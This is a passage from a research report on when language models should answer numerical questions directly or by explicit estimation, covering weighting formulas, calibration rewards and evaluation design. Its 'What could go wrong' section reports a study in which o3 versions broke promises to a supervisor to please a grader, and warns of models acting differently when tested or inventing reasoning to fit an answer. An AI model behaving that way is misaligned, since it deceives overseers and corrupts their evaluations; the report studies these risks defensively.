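The numerator equals e(e − rd), so the best weight on the direct answer is zero when r = e/d. At a lower correlation, some average of the two answers beats the explicit estimate alone. At a higher correlation, the weight is negative, so the explicit estimate should move away from the direct answer, but this makes sense only if r has been measured well.

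For example, suppose d is 0.8 and e is 0.5, so the direct answer is typically off by a factor of 6.3 and the explicit estimate by a factor of 3.2. The last column of this table combines the two answers to the magazine question, 500,000 and 156,000 copies.

| Correlation, r | Best weight on the direct answer | Standard deviation, best weights | Standard deviation, equal weights | Combined answer, best weights |
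|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | 0.42 | 0.47 | 216,000 |
| 0.3 | 20% | 0.47 | 0.53 | 197,000 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.49 | 0.57 | 176,000 |
| 0.625 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.59 | 156,000 |
| 0.8 | −28% | 0.48 | 0.62 | 113,000 |

A plain average gives about 279,000 copies. With these values of d and e, it beats the explicit estimate alone only if the correlation is below about 0.14, so averaging is not a safe default when one answer is much better than the other.

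The threshold r = e/d is the correlation we would see if the direct answer's error were the explicit estimate's error plus unrelated error. The direct answer would then contain nothing useful that the explicit estimate lacks. A model might produce such an answer by hastily multiplying the same factors without writing them out, and the assistant should drop it. A direct answer based on the circulations of other small magazines would contain separate information, so it would deserve some weight.

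The value of r for language models on rough estimates is unknown. Fortuna and Bertalanič's finding that about 91% of the variation in error repeats suggests it could be high, but their figure compares answers made by the same method. Measuring r requires questions with known answers. If a test on 20 questions gave a correlation of 0.5, the true value could easily lie between about 0.2 and 0.8. With 100 questions, the range would be about 0.35 to 0.65, and the best weight would fall from 18% at the low end to slightly below zero at the high end.

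In this example, making the explicit estimate matters more than how it is weighted against the direct answer. Moving from the direct answer to the explicit estimate cuts the typical error from a factor of 6.3 to a factor of 3.2. Combining the two with the best possible weights cuts it further, to 2.7, if their errors are independent. The further improvement is smaller if the errors are positively correlated.

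The result depends heavily on e, so an assistant that is overconfident about its breakdown will discard its direct answer too readily. The ranges of the magazine's factors imply a standard deviation of 0.48, close to the 0.5 in the example, but allowing for the disagreement among three ways of estimating the circulation raises it to 0.72. At 0.72, the direct answer should get 45% of the weight if the errors are independent, and its weight falls to zero only when their correlation reaches 0.9.

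The formula still works for answers that are systematically too high or too low if we replace d² and e² with the average squared errors, and rde with the average product of the two errors.

### Where trained intuition deserves trust

Psychologists have long disagreed about how far to trust an expert's immediate judgement. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied experts whose intuition worked. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agree that intuition should be trusted only if the environment is predictable and the person has had the opportunity to learn its regularities. Feeling confident is not a reliable sign that either condition holds. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions researchers can specify.

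Klein's evidence shows how good trained intuition can be. Firefighting commanders usually considered only one plan, which they recognised from more than a decade of experience and checked by imagining how it would unfold. Nurses in newborn intensive care could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did. At first they couldn't explain how, and some of the signs they used had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Making them calculate the risk from published factors would have left out their best information.

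Evidence on the other side includes a 1970 study by Goldberg, in which 29 clinicians classified 861 patients as psychotic or neurotic from 11 personality scores. Goldberg fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgements. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated, because it applied that clinician's approach consistently.

This argument for formulas is weaker for language models. A formula like Goldberg's removes random variation, but most of the error that Fortuna and Bertalanič measured repeats from one answer to the next. An explicit estimate therefore has to use better information to improve much on a model's direct answer.

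Training gives a language model constant feedback, but only on how well it predicts text. When many documents state a fact correctly, predicting their text is much the same as giving the right answer, so both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions roughly hold. No document gives the new magazine's circulation, so the model has never had feedback on that answer.

If the direct answer has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the explicit estimate has one of 0.5, the direct answer should get 96% of the weight when their errors are independent. Once the correlation between the errors reaches 0.2, the explicit estimate should get no weight. For example, a model that can accurately state the height of Mount Everest shouldn't adjust it with an estimate built from the thickness of rock layers.

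But these conditions don't settle the choice alone, because they don't determine e. People had poor intuitions about the number of Argentine immigrants, and breaking the question into parts made their answers nearly ten times worse. If a judgement fails Kahneman and Klein's test, that is a reason to consider an explicit estimate, but the assistant still has to check that it knows the parts better than the whole.

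### Letting one model dominate

In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator, warned against relying on a single explicit calculation. "Sequence thinking" means making a best guess at each part of one model and accepting the conclusion. "Cluster thinking" means comparing the conclusions of several approaches, such as a calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar projects, and limiting the influence of any that are very uncertain.

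Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might improve the odds of colonising space. A sequence thinker calculates the lives each saves per dollar, then reduces both figures to allow for uncertainty. Karnofsky illustrates this by cutting the vaccine figure to a quarter and the space figure to 1/8,000. The space charity still has the higher figure if its original one was more than 2,000 times the vaccine charity's, and guesses about the value of the distant future can easily make it that large.

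Karnofsky argues that one missing or badly wrong part can ruin such a calculation. He cites an argument for paying to have one's body frozen, which rests on ten propositions, each assigned a probability of 50% to 80%. If the true probability of one of them is 1 in 100,000, the conclusion fails. He also points out that successful forecasting systems combine several models. If one model disagreed with the others by a factor of ten billion, the system's builders would suspect a coding error.

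The weighting formula supports only part of this. It gives a very uncertain estimate little weight, but that weight stays the same however extreme the estimate is, so a sufficiently extreme result would still dominate the average. Karnofsky wants to limit the influence of such results.

Such a limit emerges if we allow for the chance that the breakdown contains a serious mistake. Suppose an explicit estimate has a 90% chance of being sound, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a 10% chance of being badly wrong, with a standard deviation of 3. The direct answer has a standard deviation of 0.8 and an independent error, and all the errors follow bell curves. A large gap between the two answers is then evidence of a mistake, and Bayes' rule gives these results:

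| Gap between the two answers | Chance that the explicit estimate is sound | Weight on the explicit estimate | Factor by which it moves the direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 times (the magazine) | 96% | 69% | 2.2 |
| 100 times | 79% | 58% | 15 |
| 1,000 times | 23% | 22% | 4.5 |
| 10,000 times | 1% | 7% | 1.9 |

An estimate that differs from the direct answer by a factor of 10,000 should change that answer less than one that differs by a factor of 100. Karnofsky recommends this, and it follows from ordinary probability.

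The table assumes that the direct answer is never badly wrong. But people's direct guesses about car accidents were badly wrong, and so is a model's answer when it gives the old solution to an altered riddle. If either the direct answer or the explicit estimate could be seriously wrong, a large gap between them doesn't show which one is. The assistant should then look for a third estimate made by a different method, and widen its range if it can't find one. Karnofsky favours caution about strange conclusions, but on an out-of-distribution question the familiar answer may be the least reliable one.

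Karnofsky accepts much of the case for explicit models. He thinks they make assumptions easier to discuss and help people understand a subject well enough to predict what will happen in radically unfamiliar contexts. He allows the calculation to determine the decision when someone has investigated every part thoroughly, and he suggests that the world needs more sequence thinking. His warning is about relying on explicit models to choose between actions, so an assistant can heed it and still show its calculation, as long as it gives the result limited weight.

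### Can less analysis predict better?

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues have spent decades collecting cases in which simple rules match or beat methods that use all the available information. One such rule is called take-the-best. To judge which of two cities is larger, a person first considers the most reliable clue, such as whether either is a national capital. If that clue distinguishes the cities, the person decides on that clue alone.

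Simple rules can be more accurate because every extra piece of analysis needs its own estimate, which adds error. Suppose exotic pet ownership has grown by 20% since a model's figures were collected. Ignoring the growth makes the magazine estimate too low by 0.08 on a base-10 log scale. If the model could estimate the growth only to within a factor of 2 with 90% confidence, including it would add an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.18. The simpler estimate is better because its expected squared error is 0.006, compared with 0.033 when growth is included. In general, a factor is worth adding only if the squared error from ignoring it is larger than the variance it adds.

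Similarly, in the derivation, adding a second answer never increases the expected squared error if the weights are the best ones, because the second answer's weight can always be zero, but it often increases the error if the weights are equal. Someone who doesn't know how to weigh the information can therefore do better by using less of it.

*Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) extends this argument to language models and recommends short reasoning when a model can't tell how reliable its own evidence is. The paper proves that a simplified reasoner can do best by stopping after a limited number of clues, because each clue adds information but also commits the reasoner more firmly to a view of its own reliability. "Best" here refers to a measure that combines the information gained with a penalty for that commitment, not to accuracy alone.

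Bogdan also ran an experiment with seven models, 45 questions and 7,875 responses. The models had to answer immediately, reason for about three, seven or fifteen steps, or reason with no set limit. For 31 of the questions, such as forecasts of unprecedented events, only "cannot be determined" counted as correct. The other 14 were arithmetic or probability questions with definite answers.

| Instruction | Chose "cannot be determined" |
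|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 77.1% |
| Up to three steps | 66.5% |
| About seven steps | 64.7% |
| About fifteen steps | 64.4% |
| No limit | 62.1% |

On the questions with definite answers, reasoning lowered accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points on average. On the other questions, reasoning clearly hurt three Qwen2.5 models and helped the small model Phi-3.5, while the results for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were inconclusive. None of the seven models tested had special training to reason at length, so the result may not apply to current assistants. In a stricter analysis that let the effect vary by question, the probability that reasoning hurt fell to 93.5%, just below the study's threshold of 95%.

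The results show that reasoning made some models less willing to say that a question had no answer, but not that it made numerical estimates worse. One example question for the benchmark asks whether trade within Africa will exceed 30% of the continent's total trade by 2030. A careful forecaster might put the chance at 10%, but the format offered only "yes", "no" and "cannot be determined". A model that reasoned its way to a sensible "no" would score the same as one that invented a reason for "yes".

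Most of the decline also came with the first few steps. The drop was 10.6 points between an immediate answer and three steps, and only another 2.1 between three steps and fifteen. This is weak support for shortening a long calculation, but it does suggest that an assistant should consider whether a quantity can be estimated before starting to multiply, because a half-finished calculation may make the assistant less likely to decline to answer.

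### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version, which is organised around five values, on 29 October 2026. One of the values is honesty and transparency, which according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) means being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. Under the new version, models should also use the context of a conversation to work out what people intend, such as whether a publisher wants copies per issue or per year.

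OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that an August update to the Model Spec added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how to handle false or unsupported premises. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October version with its predecessor and found the two similar in philosophy and practice.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude says the model should be calibrated, acknowledging uncertainty or missing knowledge where relevant and conveying neither more nor less confidence than it has. The constitution also treats unhelpful replies as having real downsides, so declining to answer is not automatically safe.

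Both companies' principles apply to how a model reports its answer, regardless of the method used. An assistant could satisfy them by giving a direct answer with an honest range of 1,000 to 100 million copies, even if an explicit estimate would have narrowed that range. The decision to calculate further therefore has to depend on the value of doing so.

A 2024 version of the Model Spec ranked possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking suits facts better than estimates. Almost any single figure for the magazine's circulation will be wrong, so a literal reading would favour giving no answer. A range solves this problem because it can be right, and if it isn't, the interval score distinguishes a near miss from a bad one.

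### A reply to the magazine question

A good reply starts with the range, because a reader may stop after the first sentence. It then names the weakest assumption and explains what would narrow the range. Using the three invented estimates of 32,000, 126,000 and 501,000 copies, an assistant could write:

> The magazine would probably sell between 8,000 and 2 million copies a year, with a middle estimate of about 130,000, or roughly 20,000 copies of each issue if there are six a year. I don't know of any figures for a magazine like this, so I made three estimates, based on the number of pet shops, the number of exotic animal owners and the circulation of an aquarium magazine. The highest result was 16 times the lowest. The weakest assumption is the share of owners who would subscribe. If it's a quarter of what I assumed, the estimate based on owners falls from 126,000 to about 32,000. You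 would learn much more from a trial mailing to 2,000 owners than from further calculation. If you tell me how many copies you need to sell to break even, I can estimate your chance of reaching that number.

The assistant assumes a number of issues and answers without asking first. The user can correct the assumption in a few words, so a question would only delay a useful answer. Asking first would be better if the possible meanings of the request called for completely different work.

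The mailing was suggested after comparing how much learning more about each factor would narrow the estimate. In the original breakdown, the 90% range extended a factor of about 6 either way. Learning the exact number of issues would hardly change that, but narrowing the uncertainty in the subscription rate from a factor of 4 to a factor of 1.5 would reduce it to about 3.5. Even a small trial of 2,000 letters could distinguish a rate of 1 in 50 owners, which would bring about 40 subscriptions, from a rate of 1 in 200, which would bring about 10.

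Even a wide range may be enough for the publisher to decide, depending on the break-even figure. If the magazine needs to sell 5,000 copies a year to break even, nearly the whole range lies above that. If it needs to sell 100,000, the same distribution gives about a 55% chance of success, and a trial would be worth paying for. If it needs to sell a million, the chance is about 11%.

### When declining is better

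An honest estimate adds little when its range is no narrower than what the user already believes. A publisher who expects to sell between 10,000 and 2 million copies learns almost nothing from an equally wide range, although the breakdown may still help. The assistant can tell the publisher that it can't narrow the range, and suggest a trial.

Declining is also better when a plausible wrong number could do serious harm and the user is likely to act on it. Suppose someone asks for the dose of an obscure drug, and twice the correct dose is dangerous. An unbiased estimate with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log10 scale would be more than twice the correct dose about 27% of the time. Stating a range wouldn't make the answer safe, because the user still has to choose one dose. The assistant should decline to estimate the dose and send the user to a pharmacist or the official prescribing information.

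Some users need a recorded figure, and an estimate can't replace one. A historian who wants the number of dentists in Tashkent in 1931 for a footnote needs a source. The assistant can say that it doesn't know the figure and suggest Soviet health statistics or the city's archives. If the historian only wants to know whether the city had dozens of dentists or thousands, a clearly labelled estimate would be useful.

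Some questions also have no definite answer until someone defines a term, such as how many Germans are "extremely high in Conscientiousness". The assistant should ask for a definition or choose one and state it, because widening the range to cover every possible definition would hide the fact that the term is undefined.

An assistant asked how many lawsuits a town on Mars would have can decline to forecast and still do a conditional calculation. It could say how many lawsuits 10,000 people would file at the rates of several countries, and add that it has no evidence about which rate, if any, would apply on Mars. The range of those results reflects differences among countries, so the assistant shouldn't present it as a 90% range for Mars.

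## How could a model be trained to change method at the right moment?

An assistant will weigh the benefit of an explicit estimate against the extra effort it takes only if its training rewards doing so. Developers train assistants partly by reinforcement learning. The model answers a question several times, a grader scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The usual score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

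### Why right-or-wrong grading encourages guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students taking an exam that gives no marks for a blank. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing raises the expected score however small p is. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

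"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question, giving 1 point for a correct answer and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one. An answer with probability p of being correct then earns p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points.

This works for birthdays but not for rough estimates. Like the 2024 Model Spec's ranking of outcomes, it would favour declining to give a single figure. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme ignores the size of an error.

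### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward was

R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores −0.81, and one given with 10% confidence scores −0.01.

If the answer has probability p of being right and the model states its confidence as q, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)². The last term is zero when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its confidence honestly. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

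Some other penalties for dishonest confidence can give a model a higher score for answering wrongly on purpose. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions with supporting paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs. They then tested it on similar questions and on six unfamiliar datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right.

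| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error | Accuracy, unfamiliar datasets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for honest confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward almost eliminated the calibration error on questions similar to those in training, with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar datasets it halved the error to 21 percentage points, which is still large. The reward mattered more than the instructions. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its error on similar questions only from 37 to 34 percentage points.

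*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended the reward to replies that give several answers, each with its own probability. In one example, the model gives tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. Training Qwen3-8B to give three answers helped it find more of the correct diagnoses, but the accuracy of its first answer fell from 55% to 43%.

On questions with missing information, the model's confidences in its three answers tended to add up to 100%, although the right answer was among them less than 30% of the time. The calibration error of the first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for a model trained to give one answer. A model that spread all its confidence over three estimates of the magazine's circulation would also be overconfident, because all three could be wrong. The main tests used the same kinds of task as the training, so they don't show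 how the method performs on unfamiliar subjects.

Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*. They sampled several answers to each trivia question, measured how much they varied in meaning, and converted that variation into a probability of being wrong. They then rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for stating an uncertainty close to that probability. On trivia, the resulting model's calibration error was 7.2%, compared with 15.7% for a model trained with a squared penalty like the one Damani and colleagues used. On school mathematics, which neither model had trained on, the errors were 3.2% and 33.3%.

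The two models were equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones in mathematics (AUC 0.67 for both). A model can get a low calibration error by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question, so the new reward may have improved the general level of confidence more than the judgement of each question. The reward's target also depends on disagreement between answers, so for rough estimates it could miss errors on individual questions.

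All these rewards favour a method that makes the answer more likely to be right. None of them penalises extra work, so they don't train a model to answer directly when a direct answer is good enough.

### Training a model how much to reason

Wen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *MetaCtrl*, trained a separate controller with 4 billion parameters to supervise a reasoning model whose own parameters stayed fixed. The reasoning model pauses at the ends of paragraphs, and the controller picks one of four actions:

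- continue as before
- reason more concisely
- skip steps that aren't needed
- stop and give the answer

A correct answer scores 1 plus a bonus of up to 0.5, which is largest for the shortest correct attempt at that question. A wrong answer scores −1 however short it is, so the controller can't gain by stopping early and failing.

Across four tests of mathematics and science, the controller raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 53.3% to 59.0% and cut the length of its output by 47%. It also worked on models it had not trained with, raising Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 71.0% to 74.1% and cutting its output by 54%.

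The controller mostly learned when not to intervene in the reasoning. On the hardest problems in one mathematics test, it chose "continue" 0.6% of the time before training and 77% afterwards. It chose to stop 15% of the time on the easiest problems and 5% on the hardest.

When Wen and colleagues doubled the bonus to 1, accuracy fell below that of the uncontrolled model on four of five tests. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) similarly reports that simple rewards for short answers harm training, and that the length of reasoning mainly affects questions a model can solve only some of the time.

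*DyCon* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) controls the length of a model's reasoning without retraining the model. It uses a simple formula, fitted to the model's internal activity on 600 problems, to predict how much reasoning remains. When the formula predicts that little remains, *DyCon* makes the model less likely to write words that begin another round of reflection.

These controllers set how long the model keeps thinking. For the question about dentists in Tashkent, they could make the model think longer about a remembered figure without ever prompting it to multiply the population by the number of dentists per head.

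### Training a model to choose a method

Some systems choose between methods. *ARM* (2025) describes a model trained to pick a direct answer, short reasoning, computer code or long reasoning. Its developers first had to show it examples of each format, because untrained models mixed the formats up. *ARM2* (2025) adds the option of running the code and using the result as the answer.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers*, trained a model on planning problems, such as finding the shortest route through many cities. It can write equations for a standard solver, write an exact algorithm for that type of problem, or search for a good approximate solution. Training on correctness alone can make a model settle on one method too early, so they added a bonus for correct solutions that used a less common method. If a share s of the N correct attempts used the same method,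 the bonus for each is proportional to

−log s / log N.

Suppose eight attempts succeed, six with the solver and one with each of the other methods. The formula gives each solver attempt 0.14 and each of the other two 1. This keeps all three methods in use long enough for the model to learn where each works. The paper's 32-billion-parameter model outperformed GPT-5.5 on average across the tests.

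*Hermes* (Li, Goswami and colleagues, 2026) lets a model decompose a problem by giving part of it to a fresh copy of itself. The model can also give the copy the whole problem or a solution to check. Before training, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on competition mathematics was 37.1% when it worked alone and 16.2% when it could delegate. Li and colleagues trained it on successful examples from stronger models, then rewarded correct answers. At first they told it whether to search for a solution or check one, and they gradually left more of that choice to the model. After training, it delegated effectively and varied its strategy with the problem.

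These systems show that a model can learn to choose a method from the results alone, without anyone labelling the right choice. But they learned from tasks whose answers a grader could mark right or wrong. For rough estimates, the reward has to depend on how far off the answer is.

### A proposed reward for estimates

The following reward is a proposal that combines ideas from separate lines of research. For each numerical question, the model gives a 90% range by whatever method it chooses, and training minimises

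cost = interval score + λT.

The interval score, calculated on the base-10 log scale, penalizes a range for its width and for missing the true value. T is the number of tokens the model generates, and λ is the penalty per token. T must include hidden reasoning tokens, or the model could avoid the penalty by doing its calculation there.

Suppose an explicit estimate uses 500 more tokens than a direct answer and λ is 0.001. The extra penalty is then 0.5. The expected scores in this table are invented.

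| Question | Method | Expected interval score | Extra charge | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Direct answer | 1.2 | 0 | **1.2** |
| Familiar | Explicit estimate | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Unfamiliar | Direct answer | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Unfamiliar | Explicit estimate | 3.0 | 0.5 | **3.5** |

The explicit estimate is more accurate on both questions, but the unfamiliar question is the only one where it raises the score by more than the penalty for using it. Any penalty between 0.1 and 3 would lead to the same choices.

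Each score implies a typical error. If log errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ and the 90% range contains the true answer 90% of the time, the expected interval score is (4/0.1) × 0.103σ, or about 4.1σ, where 0.103 is the height of the standard bell curve at the edge of the range. A score of 6 corresponds to a typical error of a factor of 28, and a score of 3 to a factor of about 5. On the familiar question, both methods are typically wrong by a factor of about 2. For the magazine, the standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.5 used earlier give scores of 3.3 and 2.1. The explicit estimate would lower the score by about 1.2, so it would be worth making if the charge for it were less than that.

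During training, the model tries each question several times without being given these expected scores, and the attempts that score better than the group's average become more likely. Training can therefore favour the better method only if some attempts use each one. This is a reason to begin with examples of both methods, and perhaps to add a bonus like the one Zhang and colleagues used. However, starting with examples can also reduce accuracy. When Damani and colleagues gave their mathematics model 500 examples of how to analyse uncertainty before the main training, its calibration improved, but its accuracy on unfamiliar datasets fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

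A common version of the algorithm divides each attempt's advantage by the spread of rewards in its group, which would distort the choice of method. Suppose a model can't tell five questions apart, and four are like the familiar question in the table and one is like the unfamiliar one. Always estimating explicitly lowers the reward by 0.4 on each of the four and raises it by 2.5 on the fifth, a net gain of 0.9. The division makes all five differences the same size, so explicit estimation looks worse overall because it does worse on four of the five questions. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, left out this division to preserve the scale of their rewards.

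Their experiment also shows that a proof that a reward encourages honesty isn't enough to predict how a model trained on it will behave. They trained GPT-OSS-120B to forecast events with five different rewards, each of which is highest on average when the model reports its honest probability. Calibration error ranged from 0.043 to 0.095, and average response length ranged from 363 to 2,692 tokens, although no reward depended on length. Each reward had only one run in the main comparison, so chance may explain some of the differences. Even so, developers would need to measure how much a model reasons under the interval score before setting λ.

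The closest existing method is in Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*. It scores a group of numerical answers together, and each answer's credit is how much worse the group's score would be without it. Suppose the true value is 5 and the answers are 3, 4 and 8. Squared error makes 8 the worst answer, but under this method 8 and 4 each get 0.36 and 3 gets 0.11. The 8 gets that much credit because it is the only answer above the true value.

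On an artificial task, this reward helped a small model follow the true pattern beyond the inputs it had trained on, though a specialised statistical method had a smaller error. Qwen3-4B's predictions of how fast programs would run had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the true speeds under this reward, compared with 0.60 under squared error. Park and colleagues switched off written reasoning, so their models didn't have to choose a method. The interval score would also be simpler for an assistant, because one reply contains the whole range.

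### The questions a model would learn from

The training set needs some questions on which learned judgement does better and others on which an explicit estimate does better. If explicit estimates did better on every unfamiliar question, the model could learn to use them whenever a question looked unfamiliar.

| Kind of question | Example | What it could teach |
|---|---|---|
| Well documented | Households in a country | A direct answer is enough |
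| Few data, but known parts | A new average calculated from survey records | An explicit estimate can help |
| Strange wording, known facts | The length of the Nile in glims | Unfamiliar wording doesn't mean missing facts |
| Parts known less well than the whole | Argentine immigrants to the US a year | Breaking a question down can hurt |
| Future quantity, now known | An inflation rate published after training | The range must allow for surprises |

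New statistics can come from raw datasets, as in the questions Renda and colleagues made. For forecasts, Turtel and colleagues used an approach they had introduced in *Future-as-Label* (2026) to build 8,041 yes-or-no questions from news between July 2024 and January 2026. The model saw only articles published before a cutoff date, and later articles supplied the outcome. This approach could also supply numerical questions.

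Training must leave out some subjects entirely so that the model can be tested on them. Models tended to answer too low on Hobor and colleagues' questions about American health. A model trained on half of those questions could learn to raise all its health percentages. It would then do better on the other half without having learned anything about when to trust a direct answer. Testing it on a subject left out of training, such as shipping or agriculture, would reveal this.

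Damani and colleagues' results show that the gap between familiar and unfamiliar subjects can be large. The squared penalty in Jenane and colleagues' experiment looked like a clear improvement on trivia but left the model slightly worse calibrated in mathematics than it was without training. Developers should also hold out some phrasings of questions for testing, in case the model learns to estimate explicitly whenever it sees the word "roughly". Because new facts can make a direct answer reliable, they would need to repeat the training after an update, as Fu and colleagues did for a model's judgement of what it can answer.

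### What could go wrong

A model might learn to give ranges too wide to be useful. Qin and Andriushchenko point out that coverage alone doesn't penalise such ranges. The interval score does, but a developer who, to be safe, raised its penalty for misses would weaken that protection. With a penalty of 200 per unit instead of 20, the range that scores best is a 99% range, even if the model calls it a 90% range.

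A range that accurately reflects the model's uncertainty can still be too wide to help anyone. One remedy is to let the model decline to answer for a fixed penalty. If that penalty is 5, the model should decline whenever its best range has an expected total penalty above 5. In the example, it would still give the explicit estimate for the unfamiliar question. The penalty for declining has to reflect how useful a wide range is to users, or the model will refuse questions it could help with.

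A model may also settle on a figure first and then choose factors that produce it, so that its estimate only looks like a calculation. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding a model for a single outcome can produce reasoning that merely justifies the outcome. Graders should therefore give no credit for showing steps. Under the proposed reward, steps added for show are penalised and do not improve the score.

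Developers could also have a calculator produce the final range from the stated factors. Zhang and colleagues use a similar safeguard. If a model's stated method is approximate search but its code calls an exact solver, the attempt gets no bonus for variety. For estimates, the format should allow names, units and addition, unlike the bare line of numbers in Fortuna and Bertalanič's test. But a model could still choose factors to fit a total. Scoring some factors separately, such as the number of households, would penalise the model whenever the convenient value was wrong.

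A model may also learn to please its grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents, giving different copies different accounts of what the grader rewarded. The copies then faced a coding task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. Copies of a late version broke the promise 87% of the time if their documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

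Grading estimates against an answer key rewards what the developer wants only if the key is right. FermiEval's key was wrong for its question about covering Pennsylvania with pennies, and a model that predicts the grader would learn to repeat such errors. It might also give honest ranges only when a question looks like a test, and confident single figures in ordinary conversation.

Developers can reduce these gaps by recalculating the answer keys, using measured outcomes instead of another model's opinion, and including estimates that come up naturally in longer conversations. More varied questions may not be enough. Højmark and colleagues argue that a model which correctly predicts its grader earns the same reward as one that does what its developers intend, so training doesn't favor one over the other. Developers could adapt their method to test for this directly by training one copy of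 the model on documents claiming that the grader prefers narrow ranges and another on documents claiming that it prefers wide ones, then asking both the same questions. If the second copy gives wider ranges, the model's ranges depend partly on what it expects the grader to reward.

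## How can we check that the change of method is real and that it helps?

A model trained to change methods may write out factors more often without its answers becoming more accurate. To find out whether the change helps, a tester needs the model's answers to the same questions by both methods, and reliable true values to compare them with.

### Answering every question both ways

The tester asks each question in three separate conversations, so that one answer can't influence another. One prompt requires an immediate figure, another requires an explicit estimate, and the third lets the model choose the method. The invented example below gives the absolute log error of each answer, which ignores whether the answer was too high or too low. For simplicity, it assumes the model gives the same answer whether it chooses a method or is told to use it.

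| Question | Direct | Explicit | Better method | Model's own choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households in a country | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.05 (direct) |
| Argentine immigrants to the US a year | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.85 (explicit) |
| Length of the Nile in glims | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 (explicit) |
| Car accidents in the US a year | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 (explicit) |
| Average funding of a small group of companies | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 (explicit) |
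| **Average** | **0.60** | **0.50** | **0.38** | **0.44** |

The baseline is to estimate explicitly on every question, which gives an average error of 0.50. Using the better method for each question would cut that error by 0.12. The model's own choices cut it by 0.06, half of the possible gain. The model misses the other half because it makes an explicit estimate for the question about immigrants, where its learned judgement would have been more accurate.

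Comparing the model with one that always answers directly would overstate the model's skill at choosing between methods. It would gain 0.16 of a possible 0.22, or 73%, but a model that always made an explicit estimate would gain 0.10 without choosing.

The tester should also compare the model's choices of method with random ones. The model estimated explicitly on four fifths of the questions. Picking those questions at random would give an average error of 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.60, or 0.52. The model's average error was lower, at 0.44, so its choice of method depended partly on the question.

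No real model could be expected to reach 0.38, because that figure was calculated by using the true answers to pick the more accurate method for each question. Suppose two methods are equally accurate, and their errors are independent, follow a bell curve and average 0.50 in size. Picking the more accurate method afterwards would give an average error of about 0.29, even if it were impossible to predict from the question which method would do better. A fairer standard is a simple rule for choosing between the methods, fitted to half of the questions and tested on the other half.

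Five questions are far too few for a real test. If the difference between the model's error and the explicit estimate's error has a standard deviation of 0.4 across questions, the average difference over 100 questions has a standard error of 0.04, so a gain of 0.06 could easily be due to chance. With 400 questions, the standard error falls to 0.02.

Extra thinking could also explain an improvement, as it could in the experiments on people. To control for this, we can use a fourth prompt to ask the model to think for about as long without splitting the quantity into parts.

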